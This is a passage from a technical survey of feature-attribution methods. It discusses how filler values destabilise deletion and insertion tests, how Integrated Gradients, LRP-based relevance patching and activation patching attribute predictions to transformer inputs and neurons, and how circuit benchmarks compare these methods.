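Infidelity and the deletion and insertion tests behind scores such as DiffID all require a value to replace the pixels they remove. We call this value the filler to distinguish it from IG's baseline.

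For a linear model, the filler determines which method scores best on the deletion test. Replacing feature i with a filler value cᵢ lowers the output by wᵢ(xᵢ − cᵢ), which is the feature's IG attribution when the filler is the baseline. A ranking scores best when it puts the largest drops first, so IG with that baseline gives the best possible ranking.

In the earlier investment model, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, with $20,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂, the correct ranking depends on the filler. If the filler is zero, removing x₁ lowers the output by $21,000 and removing x₂ lowers it by $10,000, so x₁ should come first. If the filler is an average investor's holdings, $19,000 in x₁ and nothing in x₂, the drops are $1,050 and $10,000, so x₂ should come first. IG with a zero baseline ranks x₁ first, so it passes the first test and fails the second, although the model and the attribution are the same in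 both.

*Back to the Baseline* proves that gradient × input, IG and two methods that cover parts of the input all give the best ranking for a linear model when the filler is zero. When the filler instead adds random positive noise to a feature, the paper concludes that the plain gradient gives the best ranking. The proof appears to contain a sign error, because positive noise on a feature with a positive weight raises the output, so the best order starts with the most negative weights. Even with the sign corrected, the best order depends only on the weights and no longer on the features' values.

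The same instability appears in real networks. The researchers computed 14,000 explanations for a ResNet50 and evaluated them with 11 fillers, including noise, single colours, shuffled pixels, and images that keep only part of the photograph's frequencies. In the deletion test, the ranking of the methods varied greatly with the filler.

The insertion test looked much more stable, but this was because about 80% of the score came from images unlike the training data, judging by their distance from the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The test starts from an image made entirely of filler, so a method can score well by getting the network back to familiar inputs quickly. On a vision transformer, the insertion ranking was somewhat unstable too.

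The ranking of attribution methods still changes with the filler when one test is subtracted from the other. *Back to the Baseline* found this with 12 methods and 10 fillers, using the Symmetric Relevance Gain, a difference that an earlier study had proposed as a remedy. DiffID has the same form, and so does the score that Achtibat and colleagues used to compare LRP rules on transformers.

A good filler should remove information without producing a strange image, but existing fillers do better on one goal by doing worse on the other. Software that paints in a plausible background fails for a network that recognises huskies by the snow around them, because it replaces snow with more snow. The paper proposes searching for an image that sets the activations in the network's second-to-last layer to zero. This balances the two goals better, but it can't make the test neutral, because for a linear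 model, IG with the filler as its baseline gives the best ranking whatever the filler is.

Cui and Fan (2026), in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE*, reject removal tests altogether, because removing one element destroys its relationship with the others. They point out that a child would not exist without its father, yet nobody would give him all the credit for the child. They would judge an explanation by its attribution error instead. But attribution error is not enough on its own, since two very different attributions can both add up to the right total.

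### Attributing the inputs of transformers

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP, their extension of DTD to transformers, on Llama 2, Flan-T5 and a vision transformer, and found it more faithful than the alternatives. They report that IG failed to remove the noise from the gradients of large transformers, even though it averages many gradients.

AttnLRP takes about as long as one backward pass. IG would take hundreds of times as much computation at the 500 or so steps that several language models need.

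Cui and Fan describe a further difficulty with vision transformers. These models cut an image into patches and add a class token, an extra vector that collects information from the patches and is used to make the final prediction. If we apply IG to the features in a middle layer, part of the credit goes to the class token, which by then mixes information from many patches, and there is no simple way to divide that credit among them. Applying IG to the pixels avoids this problem because the class token starts out the same for every image.

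To address this, they compute IG at the input of every attention layer, with 256 steps, and add up each patch's attributions across layers. The sums show which patches mattered at some stage, but no longer add up to the change in output, because the same contribution can be counted in several layers.

Cui and Fan also argue that IG can't be applied to attention weights alone, since the model computes these weights from the same features that they multiply. But it is mathematically possible to vary the weights while holding the features fixed, as researchers routinely do with other internal quantities. The result then describes an intervention on the attention weights that may be impossible to produce by changing the input.

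### What serves as the baseline inside a model

Many recent studies attribute a prediction to a language model's neurons instead of its input tokens. The standard way to check these attributions is activation patching. The researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measures how far it scores "are" above "is". Copying one neuron's activation from the second run into the first shows how much of that difference depends on the neuron.

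The activation a' from the second run serves as the baseline for the activation a from the first. Three faster methods multiply the same difference, a − a', by different slopes.

- Attribution patching uses the ordinary gradient from one of the runs, which makes it a first-order Taylor attribution.
- IG uses the average gradient on the way from a' to a.
- Relevance patching, or RelP, uses the gradient of a modified model, which treats attention weights and the divisors in normalization layers as constants, as LRP does.

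None of them requires the output to be zero at a', so the second prompt is a baseline and not a root point. If no suitable second prompt exists, researchers usually set a' to zero.

Using a single gradient also requires choosing which run to take it from. *RelP* uses the original prompt, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses the altered one. This choice can greatly change the result. For example, when an activation a rises from 0 to 2, the saturating function 1 − ReLU(1 − a) increases by 1, but attribution patching gives 2 with the gradient at a = 0 and 0 with the gradient at a = 2.

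*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes three versions of IG for internal activations.

- Conductance moves the input along the usual straight line. At each step, it multiplies the slope with respect to a neuron by the amount the neuron has just changed.
- IG-inputs moves the input too, but multiplies the neuron's average slope by its total change.
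- IG-activations moves the neuron's own activation from a' to a and keeps the rest of the run on the original input.

Two small networks show how far the two methods can diverge. In the first, the input x rises from 0 to 2, a neuron computes y = ReLU(x − 1), and the output is y². In the second, x rises from 0 to 1, two neurons each copy x, and the output is their product. In both networks, the output rises from 0 to 1.

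| Method | Credit for y | Credit for the two copies |
|---|---|---|
| Conductance | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| IG-inputs | 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| IG-activations | 1 | 1, 1 |
| RelP | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

IG-inputs assigns only half the credit in the first network because the neuron is inactive for half of the path, which lowers its average slope. IG-activations assigns twice the total credit available in the second network, but each score correctly predicts the effect of patching, since setting either copy to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. When only one neuron changes along the path, its score equals the patching effect exactly, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But using a separate path for every neuron would take longer than patching each one. An implementation with only a few backward passes has to change many neurons together, so exact agreement with patching is no longer guaranteed.

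RelP matches conductance here because it halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Arora and colleagues show that this rule makes the scores add up to the change in output, but their argument assumes a baseline of zero. If one factor stays at 1 and the other rises from 0 to 1, the product rises by 1, but RelP gives the second factor a score of only 1/2. RelP can therefore miss part of the change when the baseline is a second prompt.

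### Relevance patching against Integrated Gradients

*RelP* first compares relevance patching with attribution patching on sentences in which the model must identify who received an object. Across 100 pairs of prompts and eight models with up to 7 billion parameters, relevance patching gave scores closer to those of activation patching. The difference was largest in a set of layers in GPT-2 Large, where the correlation with activation patching was 0.956 for relevance patching and 0.006 for attribution patching. The gains were smaller for the outputs of attention layers. Relevance patching and attribution patching each need two forward passes and one backward pass.

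These figures show the weakness of a single ordinary gradient, but they don't measure IG. The paper compares RelP with IG only in a search for the circuit behind subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. RelP did about as well as ten-step IG, and somewhat better when the components were individual neurons.

Arora and colleagues ran a larger comparison on Llama 3.1 8B with four types of sentence. For each type, they used 300 pairs of prompts to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. They scored each circuit by replacing the activation of every component outside it with that component's average, then measuring how much of the preference for the correct verb form remained. A good circuit keeps nearly all of it. They also replaced the activations inside the circuit instead, which should remove the preference.

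RelP found better circuits than IG in almost every setting, and it used one backward pass where IG used ten. The main exception was a set of features that a sparse autoencoder, a separate network, had extracted from the model's running internal state. On those features, RelP did no better than IG. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. RelP still did better than IG when the researchers used a baseline of zero instead of a second prompt.

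They also compared scores for the connections between neurons. Each score is the share of the receiving neuron's activation that comes from the sending neuron, multiplied by the receiving neuron's attribution. If the sender accounts for 2 of an activation of 8, and the receiver has an attribution of 1.2, the connection gets 0.3. Starting from the top 1,000 neurons and using about 100,000 connections, RelP kept over 80% of the model's preference, more than IG did. This version of RelP blocked indirect routes through intermediate neurons. A version that included those routes did worse, so at least part of the advantage comes from measuring only direct effects.

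Ten steps is not many for IG. Inception-v3 still had an average gap of 71% at 16 steps, though the path between two similar activations may be much smoother than the path from a black image to a photograph. Arora and colleagues count numerical imprecision among IG's drawbacks. Their results show that RelP is the better choice at a tenth of the computation, but not whether it would beat an accurately computed integral.

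These tests also used a second prompt or zero as the baseline for the attributions, but replaced activations with averages in the evaluation. In the fly-vision models, matching the baseline to the replacement values made a large difference to the single-gradient method. The mismatch here affected both methods, though perhaps not equally.

The two methods largely agreed on another model, Pythia-1B. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used IG with eight steps to check the neurons that RelP had selected. The two lists of the top 50 neurons had 44 in common, and all 18 neurons of the final circuit were in the top 35 of both.

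### A benchmark with fixed baselines

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark to make such comparisons more uniform. It supplies the models, tasks and second prompts, so nobody can improve a method's score by choosing a more favourable prompt. Each method finds circuits of various sizes, and its score is the area under the curve of how much of the model's behaviour each size preserves. Attribution methods and methods that learn which components to switch off did better than most other approaches. Arora and colleagues later found that RelP was the best attribution method on this benchmark. Because the benchmark uses a fixed set of prompts, its ranking might not hold with other baselines.

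The benchmark was the basis for a public competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that two strategies worked particularly well for finding circuits: combining several methods, and discarding components whose contribution to the model's behaviour was unstable.
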